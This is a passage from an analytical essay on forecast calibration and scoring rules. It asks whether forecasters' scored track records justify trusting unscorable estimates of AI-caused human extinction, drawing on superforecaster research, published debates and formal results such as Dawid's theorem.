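# Whether a forecaster's calibration record supports trust in an AI extinction estimate

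## Calibration, scoring rules and estimates that cannot be scored

A forecaster's record consists of the probabilities they gave to events whose outcomes are now known, so anyone can score it. Some people with long and good records also publish a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, usually by a date such as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such estimates in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Nobody can score extinction estimates, because their outcomes are not known. Whether a good record makes one more credible depends on what a record measures. Much of the method for assessing records comes from meteorologists, who issue probabilities every day and learn the outcomes soon afterwards.

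### Calibration

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%), such as a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast like this is hard to call right or wrong, because it is compatible with both rain and a dry day.

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is the agreement over a whole set of forecasts between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It is usually checked by grouping the forecasts that gave the same probability and counting how many of the events happened. A well-calibrated forecaster who has said 20% on 200 occasions should see about 40 of the events happen. If the events are independent, chance alone will typically move the count by five or six in either direction, so 36 or 45 is consistent with good calibration. A count of 80 would mean that events this forecaster gave a 20% chance happened 40% of the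 time. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so no one can assess it from the forecasts alone.

An early example is *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), in which Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts in the lowest band (below 20%), which is about right, but only half of those in the highest band (80% and above). Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

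A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. The daily 30% forecast lacks discrimination, which the technical literature also calls resolution. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

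### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores $0.81$. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores $0.25$ every time.

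Published Brier scores come on two scales, which causes some confusion. Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which exactly doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the original formula, under which the 90% forecast above scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

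The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = \begin{cases} \ln p & \text{if the event happened} \\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

The 90% forecast scores $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ if the event happens and $\ln 0.1 = -2.303$ if it does not. Higher scores are better in this form, which Gneiting and Raftery use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature reverses the sign, so lower scores are better.

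The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 99%, 99.9% and 100% for it get Brier scores of 0.980, 0.998 and 1, so the penalty barely grows as the forecast approaches certainty. The log scores are −4.6, −6.9 and minus infinity, and no number of later good forecasts can offset the last of these.

Statisticians call both rules proper. Brier had noticed that weather forecasters under other marking schemes were tempted to hedge, or to "play the system", and put down something other than what they expected. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is

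$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

A rule that uses the plain gap between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under that rule, a sensible forecaster would always report 0% or 100%, unless they believed exactly 50%, in which case every report would have the same expected penalty.

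### What goes into a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, write the split in words close to these:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{base-rate term} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination}$$

To compute it, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, let $\bar{o}_k$ be the share of events in that group that happened, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share that happened overall. Then

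$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2$$

The base-rate term is the score of someone who knows only the overall frequency. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. Miscalibration grows as the stated probabilities move away from the observed frequencies. Discrimination grows as the observed frequencies differ more between groups, and it lowers the score.

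Three invented forecasters show how the parts work. It rains on 60 of 200 mornings, so the base-rate term is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Ana gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Ben says 10% on 100 mornings, 10 of which are wet, and 50% on the other 100, 50 of which are wet. Carla sorts the mornings into the same two groups as Ben but says 5% for the first and 80% for the second.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
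|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| Carla | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.216 |

Carla can tell wet mornings from dry ones as well as Ben can, but she scores slightly worse than Ana, who cannot tell them apart at all. Carla's fault is easier to fix. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. Anyone who has seen Carla's results can read her 80% as 50% and her 5% as 10%, which gives them Ben's forecasts. No such correction can make Ana's forecasts as good as Ben's. But correcting Carla's forecasts requires a count of wet and dry mornings, so this method cannot be used on a subject where no outcomes have come in.

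A forecaster's score depends partly on the difficulty of the questions, which limits its value as a credential. A forecaster who says 95% on easy questions and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster who says 60% on near toss-ups and is right 60% of the time has a score of 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the difference in their scores may be due entirely to the questions. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

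Murphy's split also calls for caution when questions cover mixed subjects. It suits a long run of the same question, such as whether it will rain. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a tournament covering elections, epidemics and bond markets, the choice of which answer counts as the "event" is arbitrary. A question-writer can ask whether a president will leave office or whether he will stay. The total score is the same either way, but the base rate changes, and the figures for calibration and discrimination can change with it. They propose averaging over many ways of labelling the answers. Calling someone "well calibrated" therefore describes their forecasts on a particular set of questions, grouped in a particular way.

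### Who the superforecasters are

Much of the argument about AI extinction estimates concerns superforecasters, a group selected for their accuracy in a forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the United States intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting geopolitical events, and the team with the lowest Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Each year it gave the name superforecasters to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

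The project first selected top performers after a season with 85 scored questions. It picked 60, five from each experimental condition, and put them into five teams of twelve for the second season. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions in the two seasons stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most.

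Picking the top 2% of any large group will catch some people who were merely lucky. If the first-year ranking had been mostly luck, the chosen 60 should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues reports that superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale in the first week after a question opened, against 0.40 for people with probability training who worked in ordinary teams. In the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that high accuracy persisted for two years running.

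This is good evidence of skill at the task. It is weaker evidence of how much of that skill the forecasters brought with them, because the project put each of them to work with eleven other top performers when it selected them. The same paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Either way, the title of superforecaster is evidence of accuracy on the kind of question that IARPA asked.

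### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate

An extinction estimate cannot be scored because nobody could check the outcome afterwards, not because extinction would be a unique event. The tournament questions were about unique events too. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. People have long disputed whether a probability for such an event even makes sense, but the question could be scored because anyone could see at the end of the year whether he was still president.

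If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the estimates. If the question runs to 2100 and extinction does not happen, the estimates cannot be scored until then, when most of the people who made them will be dead and the decisions they were meant to inform will be long past. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy among the basic obstacles to forecasting in this field, and adds that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve. Forecasters have never had any feedback on their extinction estimates, so they have had no chance to use it to improve their calibration. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) suggests that weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they get frequent feedback.

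The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on the Assad question, but not on extinction, because a "yes" can never be scored. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is $q$, reports $p$, and knows that only a "no" will be scored. The expected penalty is then $(1-q)p^2$ instead of the two-part expression above. For any $q$ below 1, this penalty is smallest at $p = 0$, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero.

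If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will be only weak evidence about which estimates of AI extinction risk were better. A forecaster who put the risk at 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and one who put it at 0.1% gave survival a 99.9% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11, even though the two estimates differ a hundredfold. That would hardly move anyone who already had a view. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1, and few people who publish a number on AI extinction choose either.

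An AI extinction estimate is unscorable, meaning that nobody can use the outcome to grade the forecaster. Critics of such estimates ask for a track record. Defenders cannot supply one for extinction, so they offer the forecaster's record on other questions. The two sides disagree about whether that record can substitute for one on extinction.

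## The argument from a scored record to an unscored estimate

The case for trusting an extinction estimate because of its author's record has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecaster's scored judgments are well calibrated.
2. The forecaster reached the extinction estimate by the same way of judging.
3. When the scored judgments in a class are well calibrated, the unscored judgments in that class are well calibrated too.
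4. So the extinction estimate deserves trust.

A class of judgments here means the set of a forecaster's forecasts that a reader groups the new estimate with when deciding how reliable it is.

Relying on a forecaster's record always means arguing from scored forecasts to an unscored one, because no forecast has been scored when someone has to act on it. Most forecasts are scored later, though, and over time the scores show whether the forecaster's skill has carried over to a new subject. Extinction estimates can't be checked this way because they are never scored.

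Anyone with the record can test whether the forecaster is well calibrated. It is harder to tell whether the forecaster judged extinction the same way as everything else, although a written rationale helps. Most of the dispute is about whether calibration carries over to the extinction estimate. The conclusion is also vague, since two people can both accept that the estimate "deserves trust" and mean quite different things.

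### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a clear version of the argument. Alexander is answering people who think probabilities make sense only in cases like drawing balls from an urn, where anyone can draw a hundred balls and count the white ones. His main example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and make money on prediction markets. Suppose a client asks them whether Congress will impeach Joe Biden, and they say 17%.

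Alexander says that number is special in several ways. Things to which Samotsvety gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets, experts and other superforecasters would independently arrive at something close to it. It goes up when the news makes impeachment more likely and down when the news makes it less likely. An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the long run than one who guessed at random or always added five percentage points to it. He thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event, but he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" if anyone has a metaphysical objection. His own shmrobability is 66% that people will land on Mars before 2050 and 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. He says readers should treat these exactly like probability estimates.

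The 20% has few of the properties that made the 17% special. No one can count how often extinctions follow a forecast of 20%, and there is no long run of extinctions over which a trader could profit. A forecaster can still move the number up or down with the news, but people disagree about which news should move it. Independent forecasters could converge on a number, but so far they haven't. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) cite the XPT in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert put it at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The 20% is also Alexander's own number, so Samotsvety's record doesn't support it.

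Alexander agrees that people hold probabilities about AI "more lightly" than probabilities about impeachment, which they hold more lightly than the weather forecast. He also points out that a probability doesn't show how much its author knows. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". He says readers who want to know how much knowledge lies behind the number can ask. That seems right, but it means that a reader who hears "20%" needs some further reason to give it weight. A defender of the estimate can offer a forecasting record as one such reason.

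### What repeats is the judging

Alexander's argument about uniqueness is stronger. AI has never caused an extinction, so an estimate has no frequency to match, and the same was true of tournament questions like the one about Assad. A forecaster's calibration describes the habit they repeated across those questions, which was to read the news, look for comparable cases, weigh the considerations and write down a number.

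The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, takes a similar view of reasoning in general. He treats people, by virtue of how they draw inferences, as instruments for finding out what is true, with reliability as a central virtue. He also notes that we often use induction to test our instruments and informants. If a thermometer has been right on a thousand days, we should trust it tomorrow, even though it hasn't yet been tested on that day.

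So uniqueness alone doesn't defeat the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They object that AI extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. But they add that this is a matter of degree, and they call track records invaluable for geopolitical questions.

The comparison with instruments also suggests how the argument could fail. A kitchen thermometer that is accurate between 0 and 100 degrees may be useless in a pottery kiln, and its owner couldn't find out by taking more readings in the kitchen.

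### The objections

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on extinction forecasts, though not to academic forecasting or to companies using the results. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reject the reasoning, and it owes them an explanation. An insurer can explain a driver's risk by pointing to accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can explain the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Neither method works for AI, they argue, which leaves the forecaster's own judgment. A forecaster who can't explain that judgment can only point to their record.

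Narayanan and Kapoor see three barriers to using a forecaster's record to support an extinction estimate. The first is the lack of a reference class, which makes it as hard to assess the forecaster as to make the forecast. A good record on elections doesn't show skill on very different questions, and they think AI extinction is too unlike anything that forecasters have been right about. The second is the low base rate. Many people would give extinction a very small probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two imaginary forecasters to argue that ordinary records provide little evidence of whether someone inflates very small probabilities. The third is the long time horizon. They think researchers might get around this by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, but they don't think it would help with the other two barriers.

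These barriers affect different parts of the argument. Dissimilarity directly challenges the premise that calibration carries over. The low base rate raises doubts about the record itself, because a forecaster can look well calibrated overall while being badly wrong about rare events. The time horizon rules out the obvious remedy of waiting to build up a record on extinction itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether forecasters judge extinction the way they judge politics. They found hardly any quantitative models in the rationales that XPT participants gave, especially for what would happen once powerful AI exists. Instead, they found speculation that anyone might engage in, such as that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet so that computers run faster. I suspect that the lack of models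 matters less than they suggest, since a good deal of successful political forecasting is informal too. Their better point is that training helps forecasters combine information and avoid common biases, but can't do much where there is little useful information to combine.

At one point they seem to give the record a little weight after all. They write that if people trust these estimates at all, they should trust those of the forecasting experts, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. That research was about other subjects, so it gives a reason to prefer one group's number only if it is also evidence about forecasts of extinction.

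The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* takes a harder line. It borrows Alexander's 17% and his word "shmrobability", and agrees with him that a record measures the calibration of a forecaster's "overall policy" and not of any one estimate. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. But superforecasters earned their calibration on short-horizon questions with a history of similar events and some mechanism for correcting course. The essay concludes that a superb record on elections is no evidence either way about whether an extinction estimate is any good.

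The essay's test for a useful probability is whether evidence could show it to be wrong. John Graunt, a London merchant, worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the same records would have shown that he was wrong. Nothing comparable constrains an extinction estimate, and the essay identifies no outcome that would show a 30% estimate was mistaken.

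This argument is a bit too broad, since no single outcome would show that a 30% forecast of an election result was mistaken either. The essay accepts election forecasts because forecasters can use outcomes to correct the policy that produced them, and a superforecaster's policy has been corrected many times. The essay still needs to show that the policy stops working when the subject changes. The absence of feedback is a good reason to doubt that the policy still works, but saying that "nothing" remains seems too strong.

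The essay is more persuasive about how people use the numbers. It argues that if a shmrobability is only a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of the human future to decide how to spend money, and that if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the same standards as other serious inputs.

### Three things "deserves trust" might mean

Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different things by "trust". Someone who says that an extinction estimate deserves trust may mean that the number is meaningful, that it is some evidence about the risk, or that other people should adopt it.

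Most of Alexander's post defends the claim that such numbers are meaningful. He argues that "about 5%" is a clearer way of saying "very unlikely", and that people who refuse to use numbers convey the same opinion less precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. The Cosmos Institute essay comes closer to denying this, since it holds that a probability that can never be corrected reports only the speaker's state of mind. Whether such numbers are meaningful doesn't depend on the forecaster's record. If extinction probabilities are meaningful at all, then so is one from someone who has never made a forecast before.

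If the number is evidence, a reader who learns it should move their own estimate towards it, perhaps only slightly. Alexander compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. A listener learns from such a report that someone who knows the subject has found certain arguments convincing, even though the report isn't itself an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this for extinction, and say that nothing makes forecasters' hunches about it more credible than anyone else's. Their reasons seem to me to support the weaker claim that no one has *shown* that forecasters are good at estimating this risk. A reader who accepts that claim should be unsure how far to move, rather than sure that they shouldn't move at all.

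Adopting the number requires much more. It means replacing one's own estimate with the forecaster's, for example in a cost-benefit calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strongest here, because a government that adopts an estimate has to defend it to people who don't share it. Alexander's arguments are mostly about whether his 20% means anything, though he could easily sound as though he is asking readers to adopt it when he tells them to treat it exactly like a probability estimate.

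### Judging experts by what others can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses a more general form of the problem: how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence, which are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of the five.

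Goldman argues that laypeople who can't answer a field's questions themselves can sometimes tell whether an expert has answered them correctly, because a statement can be out of their reach at one time and easy to check at another. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. If someone makes many such statements in advance and they keep turning out to be right, laypeople can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. They can make the same inference about a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Goldman adds that lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation for success when a question has a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help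 a patient.

Goldman offers the most respectable version of the argument from a record, and it supports some trust in claims that nobody has checked yet. On his account, part of what makes someone an expert is the ability to answer new questions in the domain, and a layperson verifies this expertise by looking at the expert's record in that domain. An astronomer who has predicted fifty eclipses deserves belief about the fifty-first, but Goldman gives no reason to extend this trust to the astronomer's views on inflation. Anyone applying his argument to extinction estimates therefore has to say what domain a superforecaster has mastered. AI extinction falls within the domain if it is "judging uncertain questions about the future", but not if it is "geopolitics over the next year or so".

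Goldman also hopes that a few verified experts can vouch for many others, by training them or by assessing their competence. Alice Huang's *Track Records* (2024) gives some reason for caution about letting a community pick out its own experts. It simulates a group of scientists trying to work out how biased a coin is, with six possible answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some with larger random errors than others. They also predict the next toss, and can all see one another's average Brier scores. Each scientist then combines their own view with those of the best-scoring colleagues. Some consult only the top 5% of the group, and others consult as much as the top half.

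Over 100 rounds and 600 runs of the simulation, the group was less accurate on average than a group whose members relied only on their own tosses, even though its weaker scientists could learn from the stronger ones. It was also much worse at recognising which of its members had accurate beliefs. Huang's explanation is that some scientists score well early on by luck, others copy them, and opinions bunch together, after which the scores can no longer separate people whose views are nearly the same. When she made everyone wait 50 rounds before consulting anybody, accuracy improved greatly. Having half of the scientists choose their informants at random also helped, but less.

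The simulation isn't a direct argument against trusting superforecasters on extinction. They were selected on dozens of scored questions and their accuracy persisted, so early luck is a smaller worry for them than for Huang's scientists. Her model also leaves out the main difficulty, because everyone in it works on the same coin throughout. Huang mentions that people sometimes treat success in one area as evidence about a neighbouring one, such as expecting a good maker of electric cars to make good electric helicopters, and says that her model doesn't cover this. The warning about copying does apply. If forecasters settle on an extinction number partly by looking at well-regarded forecasters' earlier answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this, and expect the published XPT medians to anchor later estimates.

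### Full deference and partial trust

There is a simple way to write down what adopting a forecaster's number involves:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecaster says } p) = p$$

The left side is the reader's probability for the event after learning that the forecaster said $p$. A reader who accepts the equation makes a commitment about one event. This looks much like calibration, which is a count over many past forecasts.

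This kind of deference is demanding, because a reader who starts at 10% and a reader who starts at 1% must both move to 0.38% if that is the forecaster's estimate. They must also be willing to adopt any other number the forecaster might have given. Someone who adopts a superforecaster's 0.38% but would have dismissed 60% from the same person is agreeing with the forecaster rather than deferring. Most people do defer in this sense to tomorrow's weather forecast, because they know nothing the forecasters don't and the forecasters have a long record of predicting similar days. With AI extinction, a reader may not know which forecaster to defer to, since they can't adopt both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

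A reader can also trust the forecaster partially, moving their own estimate part of the way toward the forecaster's. The rest of this section illustrates this with a small model. Its inputs are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for extinction estimates.

The model uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because differences between small probabilities get lost on the ordinary scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% is −2.2, 1% is −4.6 and 0.38% is −5.6. Suppose there is some answer that a careful judge with all the available evidence would give. The reader's own estimate misses it by an amount with standard deviation $s$. The forecaster's estimate misses it for two reasons. There is ordinary noise, with standard deviation $n$, which varies from question to question. And there is transfer error, with standard deviation $t$, which all of the forecaster's judgments in the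 new domain share. If these errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, Bayes's rule tells the reader to take a weighted average:

$$\text{new log-odds} = (1-w)\times\text{reader's log-odds} + w\times\text{forecaster's log-odds}$$

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2+t^2}$$

With $s = 1.5$, a reader whose estimate is 10% thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the careful answer lies between 2% and 33%. If the careful answer is 20% and $n = 0.5$, the forecaster will usually give an estimate between 13% and 29%, leaving transfer error aside. The table uses both values to give the reader's new probability for four sizes of transfer error.

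| | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=2$ | $t=6.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the forecaster | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Reader at 10% hears 0.38% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Reader at 1% hears 20% | 15% | 12% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A transfer error of 0.5 typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6, an error of 2 by about 7, and an error of 6.5 by more than 600. Someone who thinks that good forecasting habits carry over fairly well should use the column for $t = 0.5$, where the reader's estimate ends up close to the forecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters could be wrong about extinction by orders of magnitude. On that view, the last column fits better, and the reader should barely change their estimate.

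The answer also depends on how sure the reader was to begin with. With $t = 2$, a reader who is fairly confident in their 10% ($s = 0.5$) moves only to 8.4% on hearing 0.38%. A reader with hardly any view of their own ($s = 3$) moves to 1.1%. Two reasonable people can therefore react quite differently to the same forecaster.

Some of these assumptions are generous. If the reader and the forecaster have read the same arguments, their errors are probably not independent, and the reader will learn less from the forecaster's number than the formula implies. Transfer error may also not be centred on zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it pushes estimates upwards, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting. A reader who agrees with them should lower the forecaster's number before averaging. The model also uses the middle of the reader's range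 as their probability, although for small risks the average over the range would be higher.

Even so, the model helps to locate the disagreement. A scored record gives a reasonable idea of $n$, but it doesn't measure $t$, because all of the scored questions come from the old domain and can't reveal an error that appears only in the new one. A longer record on the same kinds of question would give a more precise estimate of $n$ but still wouldn't measure $t$. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point using election forecasters. If election forecasters all leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would be enough to show it, but no series of results will show whether forecasters lean one way on AI extinction.

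Asking more forecasters doesn't solve this if they all share the same transfer error. In the example with $t = 2$, averaging enough forecasts to remove the ordinary noise would move the reader's estimate from 3.3% to 3.2%. Similarly, Goldman argues that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their number adds nothing to his credibility.

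## What calibration over many forecasts says about one of them

Calibration is a property of averages, and very different sets of individual forecasts can have the same averages. A calibrated record is therefore weak evidence about any one of the forecasts in it. This is a problem for defenders of the AI extinction estimate even if a record on elections carries over to AI extinction, which it may not.

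### Two calibrated forecasters who disagree

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and 100 of the events happen. A says 10% every time. B says 82% on 100 of the questions, where 82 of the events happen, and 2% on the other 900, where 18 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the 100 questions where B says 82%, A says 10%. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a particular forecast is right, because it would support both numbers.

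The Brier score does separate them. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.032, because B has discrimination and A has none. But B's forecasts can be improved on too. A third forecaster who knew the outcomes could assign 100% to the events that happen and 0% to the rest, and would be just as well calibrated, with a score of 0.

Even if one of these numbers is the true probability, collecting more data wouldn't reveal which one. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows why with two imagined worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The inhabitants couldn't work out which world they live in from any amount of weather data.

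*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) concludes that a probability is the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event. The method picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from statistics on women with her genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different figure. On this view, A and B use different methods, and we can't choose between them by their calibration on the full set of questions.

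### A calibrated set in which every forecast is wrong

In the next example there is only one forecaster, who says 1% about 1,000 events. Suppose that 900 of them are of a kind that happens 0.2% of the time, and that the other 100 are of a kind that happens 8.2% of the time. The expected number of events is

$$900 \times 0.002 + 100 \times 0.082 = 1.8 + 8.2 = 10$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events, when 900 of them have a 0.2% chance and the other 100 have about an 8% chance. About ten events will happen, so the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, even though each one is either five times too high or about eight times too low. More forecasts in the same mixture wouldn't expose the mistake, since about 100 of 10,000 events would happen, which is still 1%.

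Someone could find the error only by counting the two kinds of event separately. If 1% were the correct forecast for the 100, one event would occur among them on average, so eight would clearly be too many. The pooled count doesn't show this excess because the shortage among the 900 offsets it.

Calibration limits how many of the forecasts can be badly wrong. If the true rates average 1%, then no more than 100 of the 1,000 events can have a rate of 10% or higher, and no more than 20 can have a rate of 50% or higher, because otherwise the average would exceed 1%. A reader who knows only that the forecaster is calibrated at 1% can therefore be confident that most of these events are unlikely. But any single forecast could still be completely wrong. One of the events could be certain to happen, as long as the other 999 had an average rate of about 0.9%.

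### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Perhaps good reasoning guarantees something that a count of outcomes doesn't. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid proved in his 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. It is about coherent forecasters, meaning those whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell them a combination of bets that is sure to lose.

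Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day, after seeing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. The forecasts come from a single set of beliefs about every possible course of the weather, which the forecaster updates daily. An outsider then chooses which days to check, such as the days on which the forecaster said about 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. The choice can depend on anything the forecaster knew the evening before, but not on the day's own outcome, since someone who picked only dry days could make a good forecaster look bad.

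Let $p_k$ be the share of the chosen days up to day $k$ on which it rained, and let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast for those days. Dawid's theorem is that, if the outsider goes on choosing days for ever, the forecaster gives probability 1 to

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

The proof relies on the fact that a forecaster who expected today's forecast to be too low would already have raised it. So the forecaster expects each gap between outcome and forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. The gaps behave like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games (a martingale), and their average shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

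The theorem's guarantee holds only in the forecaster's own opinion, so it offers little reassurance to anyone else. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane notes that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. By the theorem, this person is certain of being calibrated, yet a few days of weather would prove them wrong. Dawid thought his result was awkward for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster has to be sure of being well calibrated, while forecasters rarely are in practice and no realistic one would be sure of it. Suppose a coherent forecaster names a value each day that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall below. If 80% of temperatures over many days were above those values, the forecaster would have to attribute this to chance.

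The theorem also depends on feedback, which extinction forecasters don't have. Dawid contrasts daily weather forecasts with a series of guesses about unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the population of the USSR, made without learning the answers in between. He reports an argument by J. M. Harrison that people who doubt their own calibration can't treat such guesses as independent, because the same person makes them all and they may all be wrong in the same way. The argument also applies to someone who publishes a dozen estimates of risks from advanced AI and never learns the answer to any of them.

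### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid's theorem leaves open whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985) showed that a forecaster who follows a fixed, predictable rule can't, because for any such rule, some pattern of weather would leave it miscalibrated. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives a simple case in which an opponent reads each forecast and makes the event happen if and only if the forecast is below 50%, so the forecaster is always wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

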